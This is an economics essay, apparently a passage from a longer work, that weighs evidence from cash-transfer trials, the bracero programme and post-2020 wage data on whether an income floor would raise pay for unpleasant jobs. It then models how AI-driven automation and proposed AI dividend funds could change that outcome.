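None of these studies measured the dividend's effect on wages. Jones and Marinescu had data on hourly earnings, but no combination of other states closely matched Alaska's pay before 1982. The match was worse than in 98% of their comparisons, so they did not trust the results. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer point out in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (2023) that Alaska had finished a huge oil pipeline in 1977 and abolished its income tax in 1980, either of which could have changed what employers paid.

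Bibler and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at Alaska. Using data from 1994 to 2017, they compared the months before and after the October payment in years with large and small dividends. An extra $1,000 per person raised men's employment by 1.7 percentage points until about December. Women with jobs worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week until February, and those with a child aged five or under worked 2.1 fewer. Bibler and colleagues attribute the men's gain to spending and the women's shorter hours to a preference for time over pay. Overall, the extra $1,000 reduced work by about 0.8% over the year.

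These results also measure employment and hours, not pay. Even with wage data, the method would probably miss most of the effect on pay. Alaskans know that the dividend comes every year, so if it makes them choosier, employers would have to pay more in July as well as in November.

We can make a rough guess at the effect on pay from the figures Jones and Marinescu used. A 1.7-point fall in employment from people working less is about 2.6% of all jobs, and a 1-point rise from extra spending is about 1.5%. In the textbook model, the two effects would together raise pay by about 4%, or 60 cents on a $15 wage. This assumes that Alaskans respond to the dividend as lottery winners do to a prize.

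The dividend could also have lowered pay. In *The Alaska Dividend Program*, Goldsmith (2010) explains that it may attract people from other states. Someone who would move for a salary of $50,000 might come for $48,500 plus a $1,500 dividend. As more people arrive, employers can fill jobs for less, so they gain part of the dividend's benefit. Goldsmith compares this to Hawaii, where the beaches probably help hold wages down.

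This could also produce the result that critics of income floors fear, without a taper or a duty to work. But it depends on people being able to move from places without the payment, so it matters much less when the payment covers a whole country. Goldsmith knew of no evidence that it had happened. In a 1984 survey, nobody said they had moved to Alaska for the dividend, although the programme was new and many people doubted it would last. Jones and Marinescu's appendix shows a surge of arrivals just before 1982, probably because of oil, but their employment results change little when they adjust for it.

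Migration can also weaken the effect of spending, because employers have less need to raise pay if newcomers fill the new jobs. Goldsmith roughly estimates that the dividend created 10,000 jobs and drew 15,000 to 20,000 people to the state to take advantage of them.

### Why the dividend is a weak test of refusing work

Hardly anyone could live on the dividend. In 2009 it was $1,305, about 3% of average income. A household of two would have received $2,610, while the federal poverty guideline for a household that size in Alaska was $18,210. Widerquist's "power to say no" requires a payment large enough to live on, so we can learn little about it from Alaska. Only 1% of people in the 1984 survey said they worked less because of the dividend.

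In the earlier worked example, without an income floor, a bad job had to pay a premium of $160 a month. The average Alaskan dividend, about $125 a month, would raise that premium to about $172. That is an increase of roughly 7 cents an hour, too small to detect even in very good wage data.

Jones and Marinescu reply that the lottery study found no strong sign that large prizes have a disproportionate effect, so the Alaskan results may still be relevant to a bigger payment. But 90% of the winners in that study received $1,400 or less. Someone who works a few hours less after a small win may behave very differently if they can afford to quit.

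Like Dauphin's payments, the dividend did not come out of local taxes, but it used money the state could have spent in other ways. Goldsmith thinks the state would probably have built more roads, harbours and other projects, which would have created fewer jobs than the dividend.

### Large grants in western Kenya

In Kenya, researchers chose at random which villages received money. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) covers 653 villages in Siaya County, near Lake Victoria. Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, in three instalments over eight months. The eligible households were those in the chosen villages with thatched roofs, about a third of the households there.

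Most households in the area did not receive a grant, but the grants were so large, about 75% of a recipient household's yearly spending, that they added up to roughly 16% of the local economy's annual output at their peak. The researchers chose two-thirds of the villages for grants in some areas and one-third in others, which let them see how the grants affected people nearby.

The table shows the estimated effects in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices, with standard errors in brackets.

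| | Average without grants nearby | Recipient households | Other households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $0.70 | +$0.04 (0.04) | +$0.19 (0.10) |
| Household's hours of work in the past week | 63 | +1.4 (3.7) | −4.7 (3.2) |
| Household's wage earnings in a year | $495 | +$74 (61) | +$183 (66) |

The first column comes from villages that got no grants in areas where few did, so some money probably reached them too.

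Recipients did not work less, so there is no sign that they were refusing jobs. Pay rose most for people who had received nothing. Their hourly wage was about 27% higher, although the standard error is large enough that the true rise could be close to zero. Egger and colleagues suggest that these households, which were mostly better off, may have gained more when demand grew because they do different kinds of work from the poorer recipients.

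The businesses' accounts also suggest that pay rose because people spent more. Sales rose by 65% in villages that got grants and by 48% in those that didn't, and wage bills rose by more than two-thirds in both. Average inflation was only 0.1%, so the higher pay was a real gain. Egger and colleagues think businesses could sell more without much extra labour because they had been idle for much of the day. The average non-farm business had only 1.9 customers an hour. Hourly pay may have risen partly because employees were busier, which is different from employers paying more for unpleasant jobs.

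Like Alaska's dividend, the Kenyan grants are a poor test of whether people will turn down work, but for a different reason. A typical household answered the final survey about 11 months after its last instalment. It knew no more money was coming and had probably spent most of what it received, so the grant gave it little reason to turn down work.

The money also came from donors outside the area. Recipients spent about 76 cents of each dollar on things produced locally. If the government had raised the money by taxing people nearby who would have spent 60 cents of each dollar locally, the grants would have added only 16 cents of local spending per dollar. A national floor could still raise spending if it moved money from richer people to poorer ones, but by much less than these grants did.

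### The basic income villages

A second Kenyan trial is closer to a universal basic income. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income in Kenya* describes it as paying everyone in a community enough to meet basic needs. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*, it targeted adults, and the researchers followed 14,474 households in 295 villages. GiveDirectly promised some villages payments for 12 years, while others received money for a shorter time or in a lump sum.

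Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya*, found that the basic income villages gained more businesses with higher sales, mostly outside farming. People did as much work in total as before, but moved from wage work to self-employment. Early press coverage of the trial reported that wages in the villages rose because fewer people were competing for paid jobs.

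If that is right, pay rose while people did less wage work. In the textbook model, this happens only when the payments reduce the supply of workers more than the extra spending raises demand for them. It would be the best evidence in either country that a floor lets people leave employers and forces employers to pay more. It also fits Van Parijs's expectation that a larger payment would make it easier to become self-employed.

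But people may have left wage work because they could now buy stock for a shop, not because they disliked their jobs. Working for oneself also seems much less common in richer countries. In the Siaya study, about half the households in villages without grants already had someone working for themselves. In the American OpenResearch study and the German trial, the payments did not lead more people to start businesses. A general rise in village wages also wouldn't show whether heavy or dirty work gained more than other jobs.

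*Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises two outside evaluations of the trial. According to the post, one of them raised concerns about relying on self-reported data and about using the results to predict how a basic income would affect an entire economy. Two of the researchers, Michael Faye and Paul Niehaus, have ties to GiveDirectly. Niehaus co-founded it and was its chairman when the Siaya study came out.

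### Newer schemes

Two newer schemes cover whole areas. In late 2025, the Marshall Islands began paying its resident citizens about $200 every three months. South Korea chose several rural counties for a trial in 2026 and 2027 that pays each resident 150,000 won (about $100) a month in local vouchers. Both payments are too small to live on, so the schemes are more likely to show how extra spending affects wages than how refusing work does.

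South Korea's vouchers are designed to keep that spending in the area, and the government hopes they will also stop people leaving the countryside. If they do, employers will have more workers to choose from, as Goldsmith expected in Alaska, which could offset some of the rise in pay. To separate these effects, researchers would need to record pay by occupation, before and during the payments, in the counties that receive them and in similar counties that don't. The Marshall Islands scheme covers the whole country, so it has no domestic comparison group.

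## What employers do when fewer people will take a bad job

Even if an income floor leads people to turn down bad jobs, employers will raise pay only if that is the cheapest way to get the work done. They can also improve the job, buy machines, hire people who don't receive the floor, or leave the work undone.

Suppose a laundry employs ten people in a hot, damp washroom at $15 an hour, and each works 2,000 hours a year. After an income floor begins, the laundry can't fill all ten places for less than $18 an hour. The table lists the laundry's choices, with made-up costs.

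| What the laundry does | Extra cost per year | New hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Raises pay for all ten | $60,000 | $18 |
| Spends $25,000 a year on ventilation, after which ten people will come for $16 | $45,000 | $16 |
| Spends $180,000 a year on machines and keeps the five people who will work for $16 | $40,000 | $16 |
| Spends $30,000 a year to recruit and house ten people who don't get the floor | $30,000 | $15 |

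This laundry would raise pay only if it had no other option. The machines were available before the income floor, but when the wage was $15 an hour, switching to them would have added $30,000 a year to its costs.

A laundry employing only two washers would raise pay without improving ventilation, because that would cost $12,000 a year, compared with $29,000 for the same ventilation and a $1 raise. Ventilation and machines cost about the same however few people work there, so small employers are more likely to raise pay. Employers whose staff work by hand in other people's buildings, such as drain cleaners and home carers, are also more likely to do so. Improving conditions makes sense when many workers share a problem that money can fix, such as heat or fumes, but equipment won't raise a job's low standing.

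An employer that raises pay has to cover the extra cost. If washroom wages are a fifth of a laundry's costs, raising them by 20% increases its costs by 4%. Under a national income floor, other laundries would face the same shortage of workers, so they could all charge more. A clothing factory that competes with imports couldn't raise its prices as easily, and might close or move abroad.

### Farms without the braceros

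From 1942 to 1964, the bracero programme let Mexicans work seasonally on American farms, and at its height nearly half a million came each year. The US government ended it to raise pay and employment for American farm workers. Picking crops by hand is hard work, and many farms suddenly had far fewer people to do it. This was not a test of an income floor, because nobody received money for refusing the work.

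*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) uses old government surveys of farm pay and employment to compare states by how heavily they had relied on braceros. NBER's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017) summarises the results.

| States | Braceros' share of seasonal farm workers | Rise in farm pay, 1964–69 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 that relied on them most | about a third | 14% |
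| 17 that relied on them a little | 3–4% | 14% |
| 23 that had none | 0% | 21% |

Pay rose no faster in the states that lost a third of their seasonal workers than in states without braceros. If anything, it rose more slowly, the opposite of what the government wanted, though the difference could be due to chance. American workers did not replace the braceros. Undocumented workers do not seem to have replaced them either, since over 99% of the last braceros returned to Mexico and border arrests barely rose in the next few years.

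Clemens and colleagues also calculated that losing a third of farm workers should have raised pay by about 13% if farms had kept the same machinery and grown the same amount, or by about 3% if they had bought more of the kind of equipment they already used. The data rule out both increases.

The textbook model used earlier for the income trials does even worse. Under the same assumptions, it predicts that losing a third of the hours raises pay by about a third. To keep the rise below 3%, employers would have to want at least 10% less work for each 1% rise in pay, instead of the 0.3% assumed. That is plausible only if they have another way to harvest or can easily switch crops.

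Tomato-harvesting machines that roughly doubled each worker's output had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few farms bought them while braceros were available. Once the programme ended, California's growers quickly switched to machines, while growers in Ohio, which the change did not affect, did not. Production of tomatoes dipped only briefly, as did production of cotton, which machines could also pick.

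Most other crops had no comparable machine. Production of five out of six such crops fell sharply and stayed lower in the states that had used braceros. Growers there competed with farms that had lost no workers, so they couldn't simply charge more to cover higher wages.

In an older study described in Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017), Wise estimated that wages for winter melons rose by 67% and that the number of American workers more than doubled. Growers planted 26% less land, total employment fell by 22%, and melon prices rose by 6%.

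Both results may be right, because melons were a small part of farm work and a raise for melon workers might hardly change a state's average. The comparison of 46 states is stronger evidence, though, because a bad harvest or a change in demand can easily distort an estimate for a single crop. The melon figures also show why customers might not notice a large raise. If wages were about a tenth of the cost of a melon, a 67% raise would add roughly 7% to that cost.

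The shortage also encouraged people to invent new machines. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, used a text search to match patents to crops and found a sharp increase in inventions for the crops that had lost the most workers, especially for the most labour-intensive tasks. Changes in farm values suggest that the owners were still worse off than if they had kept the braceros.

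Van der Veen and Van Parijs hoped that a floor would make employers replace drudgery with machines, and the tomato harvest shows that this can happen quickly. They also expected pay for the remaining unpleasant work to rise, but across these farms it did not. The surveys recorded only pay and the number of workers, so they don't show whether the remaining jobs were any less gruelling.

### Low-wage work after 2020

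American employers faced a much broader shortage of workers after the first pandemic lockdowns, and this time they raised pay. In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) found that wages grew fastest for the lowest-paid workers. This reversed about a third of the growth in the gap between high and low earners since 1980. Low-wage workers gained more in states where employers had more trouble hiring. The gains went mostly to people who changed employers, particularly young people with no college education.

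Many of these employers needed staff on site and couldn't quickly replace them with machines. In *Rising Inequality at the Bottom*, O'Trakoun (2026) attributes the raises to soaring demand for low-paid workers who serve customers in person. A restaurant with customers queuing has good reason to pay more for a dishwasher.

Office employers may have offered flexible hours and home working while blue-collar workers received higher wages, according to notes on a talk by Autor in Markus' Academy's *Unexpected Compression*. A dishwasher can't work from home, so a restaurant has less to offer besides money.

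The Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* reports inflation-adjusted hourly pay at different points in the wage distribution. A worker at the 10th percentile earns more than 10% of workers.

| Point in the wage distribution | Hourly pay in 2025 | Change, 2019–24 | Change, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $14.56 | +15.4% | −0.3% |
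| Median | $25.67 | +5.8% | +0.8% |
| 90th percentile | $64.52 | +7.0% | +0.4% |

Low-paid workers stopped gaining in 2025, when unemployment rose and hiring slowed, but they kept their earlier gains. In *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, Dube adjusted for workers' age, education and gender up to November 2025 and found that the bottom had gained even more relative to the rest. The adjustment matters because some of the rise could have come from low-paid people losing their jobs, as many did in 2020, rather than from raises.

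Other data suggest low-paid workers have been losing ground for longer. O'Trakoun found that weekly earnings in the bottom tenth had grown more slowly than median earnings since 2023. Weekly earnings also depend on hours, which may explain part of the difference from the hourly figures. A researcher interviewed by Spotlight on Poverty (2026) said real wages in the bottom half were still lower than they would have been if their 2015–2020 growth had continued.

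The typical raise for the lowest-paid quarter of workers was 3.5% in June 2026, down from a peak of 8.0% in October 2022, according to Poleg's *Data Dashboard*. The highest-paid quarter got 4.0%. Wages still grew faster for people who changed jobs, at 5.0% in August compared with 3.6% for those who stayed, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Wage Growth Tracker* (2026).

This episode supports Green's view that workers gain when they have better jobs to go to. An income floor would produce similar raises only if it led enough people to stay out of work that employers competed for the rest.

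Low-paid work also isn't always unpleasant. Autor and colleagues sorted workers by pay, education and age, not by how dangerous or dirty their jobs were, so their results don't show whether abattoirs had to raise pay more than gift shops did.

### Benefits that ended when people took a job

In spring 2020 the US government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and in 2021 it added $300 a week. Many people could get more from these benefits than from their old jobs. Unlike an income floor, the benefits stopped when people went back to work, so they should have raised the lowest pay people would accept by more than a floor of the same size would. But the supplements lasted only a few months at a time, so people had less reason to rely on them than on a permanent floor.

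Gervais, Hosseini and Warren estimated in *Unemployment Insurance, Wage Pass-Through, and Endogenous Take-Up* (2026) that the expanded benefits raised the lowest pay people would accept by 8 to 12%, or $1.20 to $1.80 on a $15 wage. Pay in the next job rose by 9% among people eligible for benefits.

This response is much bigger than in ordinary times. When Gervais and colleagues compared people with different weekly benefits, someone with twice the benefit wanted only about 1% more pay. Part of the difference may be because benefits rose so much, or because people feared catching the virus at work.

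Motghare found less evidence of an effect on pay. People eligible for an extra $300 a week in 2020 were as likely to change employers as those who were not. They may have earned slightly more when they returned to work, but in one of the two comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

Rinz and Wasser (2026), in *Unemployment Insurance Generosity and Wage Determination*, found that more generous benefits modestly raised the pay of people hired from unemployment, and raised the pay of people who changed jobs or stayed in the same one by a similar amount. This suggests that employers who have to offer more to new recruits may also pay existing staff more. The finding conflicts with the Austrian research that Green cites, which found no effect of benefits on wages.

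Low-wage employers had trouble hiring. The Richmond Fed describes research in which employment at low-wage businesses fell further behind employment at high-wage ones until the $600 supplement was about to expire. By one estimate, the supplement reduced employment at low-wage workplaces by 6 percentage points more than at high-wage ones, though earlier estimates of its effect were far smaller. Low-wage employers raised pay faster, but they also gave their existing staff longer hours, so a shortage of applicants can make a bad job worse for the people who stay in it.

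Nicolas Petrosky-Nadeau and Robert Valletta found that the $300 supplement made people slightly less likely to accept a job, while the $600 supplement had a moderate effect (reported in Business Journal Daily's *Expanded Unemployment Has 'Small but Noticeable' Effect on Job Acceptance*, 2021). Three hundred dollars a week is about $1,300 a month, more than most of the recent American pilots paid. People lost the supplement when they took a job, but they would keep an income floor, so a floor of similar size would probably have an even smaller effect, unless its permanence made a big difference.

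### Workers outside the floor

Suppose a meatpacking plant needs 100 workers, and an income floor raises the lowest wage that local people will accept from $16 an hour to $20. If 100 people the floor doesn't cover will come for $16, the plant can hire them and keep paying $16. If immigration rules let it bring in only 60, it can make do with them and produce less, or hire 40 local people at $20. If it hires the local people, it will probably have to pay the other 60 workers $20 too.

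Evidence from a visa lottery suggests that many employers would produce less. The United States caps H-2B visas, which cover temporary low-skilled jobs outside farming, and employers enter a lottery for them. Clemens and Lewis surveyed firms in the 2021 lottery. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The effect of low-skilled immigration on domestic labor* (2022), a 10% increase in foreign workers raised a firm's production by about 1.6%, and the winners did not employ fewer Americans. So firms that lost generally did not make up for it by hiring local people.

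German farms had a similar experience when the government briefly banned seasonal workers from entering the country during the pandemic. *Seasonal workers wanted! Germany’s seasonal labour migration regime and the COVID-19 pandemic* describes job-matching websites and financial incentives for residents to take farm work, but few did.

Employers in the Gulf states can fill unpleasant jobs by recruiting freely abroad. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens are a small minority and receive generous state support funded by oil and gas revenue. Migrants, many of them from South Asia, do most of the building, cleaning and domestic work at low pay. Their pay depends largely on what they could earn at home, so employers don't need to offer what a citizen would want for the same job. Many migrants have also needed their employer's permission to change jobs, which makes it harder for them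 to bargain.

The Gulf states are not a clear test of an income floor, however. Citizens receive much of their support as well-paid government jobs, which draw them away from other work in a way an unconditional payment would not. These countries also had small populations when oil made them rich, and would have needed many foreign workers to build their cities anyway.

Schultz and Kreiger (2026), in *Nonresidents Working in Alaska*, classified workers as residents or nonresidents by whether they had applied for the state's yearly oil dividend, so their figures also show which workers don't receive it. In 2024, 81.5% of Alaska's 18,841 seafood processing workers had not applied, compared with 22.9% of all workers in the state. Manufacturing in Alaska is mostly fish processing, and only about 2% of the nonresidents who worked in it in 2023 had become residents a year later.

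Alaskans seem to leave much of the state's wet, cold and repetitive seafood processing to nonresidents for reasons other than the dividend, which is worth only about $125 a month. Residents everywhere in the state can claim the same dividend, yet nonresidents held 97% of the processing jobs in Bristol Bay and only 45% in Kodiak. The average processing worker earned about $12,300 over the year in Bristol Bay and $39,600 in Kodiak, probably because Kodiak's plants run for much more of the year. Schultz and Kreiger link high shares of nonresidents to seasonal work, remote sites and specialised skills.

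The figures for other jobs don't suggest that the dividend makes Alaskans avoid dirty work either. Residents held about 81% of janitor and cleaner jobs, but only 47% of airline pilot jobs, which are much better paid and more prestigious.

Alaska's seafood processors raised pay when workers became scarce. Alaska Public Media's *Alaska seafood processing workers made more money in 2023* (2024) reports that they hired fewer people that year, paid them more and relied more on nonresidents. Dan Robinson, the state economist who analysed the figures, said he would expect this from an industry struggling to find workers. Most of the nonresidents did not need a visa. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska seafood processing workers made more money in 2023* (2024), the federal government approved 554 H-2B positions in seafood processing that year, equal to at most about one in forty of the industry's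 workers.

Under a national floor, employers could not turn to Americans who didn't receive it. They would have to recruit abroad, and immigration rules would determine how many people they could bring in. The floor would probably have much less effect on the pay of unpleasant jobs if employers could hire freely from poorer countries.

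## What automation would change

In all the trials, employers still needed about as many workers as before the payments began. If machines took over much of that work, people might receive a far larger floor than any trial has paid, and many of them might be competing for the few jobs left, some of them unpleasant. The larger floor would make it harder to attract people to the unpleasant jobs, but the loss of other jobs would make it easier.

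The prospect of AI replacing workers was the reason for one of the main trials. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million that the OpenResearch study paid out (Baggott, 2024, *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has often said that people who lose their jobs to AI may need some kind of basic income. Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the study, told Onello that Altman had originally wanted ways to soften those losses (*Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?*).

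### AI dividends and public wealth funds

AI companies and politicians have since proposed several ways to give the public a share of AI's profits. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, includes a national investment fund in which every citizen would have a stake, but OpenAI has not specified where the money would come from. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes Altman's separate suggestion that companies above a certain value should give up shares worth 2.5% of their value each year. In July 2026 Altman reportedly made a much smaller proposal, to give 5% of OpenAI's own shares to a US sovereign wealth fund (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake*, 2026).

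Anthropic, a rival AI company, lists a universal basic income and AI wealth funds as possibilities if unemployment rises above its historical peaks, but is not yet ready to recommend specific policies for that case (Anthropic, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it.

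In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump has also talked about making the public partners in AI companies. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne calls for a National AI Dividend Fund. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said that basic income deserves serious consideration, according to *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026).

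These payments would start small. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% dividend would give everyone just over $1,000 a year, or about $86 a month. In the earlier example, a worker wanted 10% more income to take a bad job, so $86 would raise the premium by less than $9 a month. Altman's 5% stake would pay even less. For every $1 trillion OpenAI is worth, the same dividend rate would give each American about $7 a year.

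A basic income of $5,000 a month for everyone would cost about $20 trillion a year, roughly two-thirds of what the US economy now produces. The country could afford that only if machines had made it much richer. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) describes government payments that Elon Musk calls *Universal High Income*, a name that suggests he has something on this scale in mind.

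### A $5,000 floor and a $500 wage

Suppose the worker in the earlier example gets an income floor of $5,000 a month, and automation has cut the pay of an ordinary job from $1,600 to $500. The worker's total income in the ordinary job is $5,500. To take the bad job, the worker needs 10% more, or $6,050, so the bad job has to pay $1,050.

| | Floor | Ordinary job pays | Bad job must pay | Premium |
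|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | none | $1,600 | $1,760 | $160 |
| After automation | none | $500 | $550 | $50 |
| After automation | $86 | $500 | $559 | $59 |
| After automation | $1,000 | $500 | $650 | $150 |
| After automation | $5,000 | $500 | $1,050 | $550 |

With the large floor, the bad job pays $1,050, which is more than twice as much as the ordinary one but much less than the $1,760 it paid before automation. Dirty work could therefore become the best-paid manual work and still pay less than it does today.

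In this model, somebody with $5,000 a month would take an ordinary job for another $500 if they wanted 10% more income to leave the house for it. Somebody who wanted 20% more would need $1,000 for the ordinary job and $1,600 for an unpleasant one. A floor this large could therefore raise the pay of every job that employers still need people to do, and raise it more for the unpleasant ones.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the extra money people want for a bad job rises in proportion to their income. If a 10% rise in income raised that extra by only 5%, the bad job would have to pay about $800. If people wanted the same extra $160 however rich they were, the bad job would pay $660 with or without the floor. None of the trials paid enough to show which assumption is closest to the truth.

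### More people competing for fewer jobs

The example takes the $500 wage as given, but displaced workers would affect it. In a group of 100 workers, 40 might do low-paid manual jobs. If AI replaces 10 of the other 60 and they all look for manual work, 50 people will compete for work that 40 used to do. In the textbook model used for the earlier trials, manual pay would fall by 20%, for example from $15 an hour to $12.

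Pay would return to $15 only if a floor led those 50 people to work a fifth fewer hours at any given wage. The payments in Denver in the 1970s reduced couples' hours by 12%, and a reduction of that size would raise pay to about $13.60. The four largest recent American pilots reduced recipients' work by about 6%, which would raise pay to about $12.80. Floors of the size that governments and charities have tried would probably offset only part of a displacement this large.

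Many office workers displaced by automation would not move into manual work. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) models how automation affects pay in different occupations, and its results depend on how readily workers move between them. If few accountants can become roofers, roofers' pay holds up and accountants bear most of the loss. Jobs that need little training, such as cleaning, are easier to enter, so they would probably attract the most newcomers.

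Automation can also lower the premium for dirty work by reducing how many people employers need. In the earlier example with ten potential workers, employers had to pay an extra $3 an hour to fill three dirty jobs, because the third person wouldn't accept less. If machines do two of those jobs, employers need only the least squeamish person, who wants an extra $1.

Some people might do the remaining work for very little extra pay. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, and asked workers how much guaranteed income they would need to give up their job. Most said they would leave for an income equal to their salary, but 20% said they would stay even for 120% of it. The share who would stay was 17% among blue-collar workers and 21% among white-collar workers. If machines took over five-sixths of blue-collar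 work, the blue-collar workers who would stay might be able to do the rest.

However, blue-collar work includes both cabinetmaking and slaughtering pigs, and the enthusiasts may mostly do jobs like cabinetmaking. The survey also asked about a hypothetical offer of money in place of pay, and people's answers may not match what they would do. With an income floor, fewer would quit because they could keep their pay as well.

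### Which jobs machines are reaching

So far, AI seems to be affecting office jobs more than dirty ones. Anthropic cites research in which entry-level workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI have had weaker employment growth in recent years. Mureithi reports that Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and to cause considerable disruption in business services, banking and insurance. Earlier computers mostly took over routine tasks, but Jacobs cites evidence that AI can also do office work that isn't routine.

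Both Anthropic and OpenAI expect care and teaching to be among the jobs that last. Many unpleasant manual jobs may last too, but physical work is not always hard to automate. Robots have welded and painted cars for decades, and machines took over the tomato harvest after 1964. Those machines work in factories and fields laid out to suit them, whereas drain cleaners and home carers work in many different buildings, which may make their jobs harder to automate.

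Computer scientists call part of this difficulty Moravec's paradox. Walking through a cluttered room is easy for people but takes a machine a lot of computing, while many tasks that people find hard, such as mathematics, take much less. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) estimates that a language model like GPT-4 needs at most about 10¹³ calculations a second for a reasoning task, and that the world's AI computers could do about 10²² in 2025. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo estimates that the human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second.

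If a robot needed as much computing power as a brain, the world's AI computers in 2025 could have run between 10,000 and a million robots. The same computers could have run at least a billion reasoning tasks. If capacity doubled every year, they could run between 10 million and a billion robots after about ten years. These figures are rough, because many machines do physical work with much less computing than a brain, and somebody also has to build the robots. They suggest that automation of dirty and physical work could lag behind automation of office work for some years, but not necessarily permanently.

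### What a machine would cost

Restrepo's paper is about what happens to wages after that. It assumes that AI can do any job, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is essential to economic growth, and machines eventually do all of it, with or without people alongside. A person who still does such work earns what it would cost to have a machine do it:

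pay = price of computing × computing needed to do the job

Other work, perhaps including hospitality and crafts, is not essential for growth, and people may go on doing some of it. In Restrepo's account, they keep this work because so many people are available to do it that their pay is low. They earn less than a machine would cost, and if they earned more, employers would use the machine.

Average wages in this economy are still higher than they were before AI could do everything, but nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of computing power. Workers' share of national income falls towards zero, so the money for an income floor would have to come from those owners. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, also doubts that customers' preference for human workers would protect many jobs, because enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human.

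The part of the model that determines wages assumes a fixed number of workers for each skill and ignores how much they dislike their jobs. Neither assumption would hold with an income floor. If a machine could do the bad job in the worked example for $800 a month, no employer would pay a worker $1,050 to do it. The worker who wants 10% more income to take the job would turn it down at $800. Somebody who wants only 5% more would take it for $775, and machines would do the remaining work. So a floor could raise the pay of unpleasant work, but only up to the cost of the machine. Workers would get the full $1,050 only in jobs that machines do badly or expensively, and only if customers would still pay for the work at that price.

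The model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows why a floor might not slow automation. Suppose ten firms sell to the same customers, and a worker who loses their job spends $2,000 less a month. The firm that replaced the worker loses only $200 of those sales, and its competitors lose the rest, so firms automate more than is best for them as a group. A basic income raises every firm's sales whether or not that firm automates, so it doesn't change the decision.

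That result assumes the saving from replacing a worker stays fixed. In the worked example, the floor raises the cost of employing someone in the bad job from $550 to $1,050, so replacing them saves the employer $500 a month more. Van der Veen and Van Parijs hoped for this effect. But the job may no longer exist for people who would have liked it at $1,050.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a harsher future, cited by Anthropic, in which output doubles but wages collapse. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment in new capital. Wages can keep rising if some tasks always remain too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines learn to do everything. An ordinary job might then pay $100 a month. The bad job would pay $110 with no floor, and would have to pay $610 with a $5,000 floor. As wages fall, the pay of any remaining unpleasant work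 depends more on the floor.

### If workers stay scarce

Other economists expect automation to raise wages. If output per worker rises from $100 to $140 while workers' share of it falls from 60% to 50%, their pay still rises from $60 to $70. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the fall in workers' share accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. In all twelve industrialised countries they studied, they estimate that workers' share is still above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise pay.

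*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) works out when AI would have this effect. The answer depends on σ, which measures how easily employers can swap workers for AI. If σ is 2, for example, employers use 2% more AI per worker when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to workers. AI lowers workers' share of income if σ is greater than 1, but it lowers their pay only if σ is greater than 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to other capital, such as buildings. If α is a third, AI raises pay but lowers workers' share when σ is between 1 and 3.

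These results concern average pay, which could rise even if cleaners' pay fell. But there are signs that some jobs will stay short of workers. Anthropic points to persistent shortages in American health care and teaching. Nahles expects AI to create about as many jobs in Germany as it eliminates, although displaced workers may lack the skills for the new ones.

If workers stayed scarce, unpleasant work might pay more with or without a floor, as low-paid work did after 2020. In the worked example, if ordinary pay rose from $1,600 to $2,000, the bad job would have to pay $2,200 with no floor and $2,300 with a floor of $1,000. The shortage would then cause most of the increase.

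Governments could also pay people to fill the shortages. Under Anthropic's proposal, if unemployment reached about 10%, the government would make monthly payments to displaced workers who had run out of unemployment benefit, and larger ones to those who took jobs in short-staffed fields such as elder care. Because the extra money would depend on taking the job, employers could capture some of it by offering less, as they do with the EITC. If the government added $300 a month for taking the bad job in the $5,000 example, employers could fill it for $750 instead of $1,050.

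### How far the trials can be stretched

The OpenResearch payments came to $36,000 per person over three years. A floor of $5,000 a month would pay someone $2.4 million over 40 years, about 67 times as much. According to Baggott, OpenResearch recipients earned about $1,500 a year less, or 12.5 cents for each dollar they received. At that rate, a $5,000 floor would reduce monthly earnings by $625, which is more than the $500 wage in the example.

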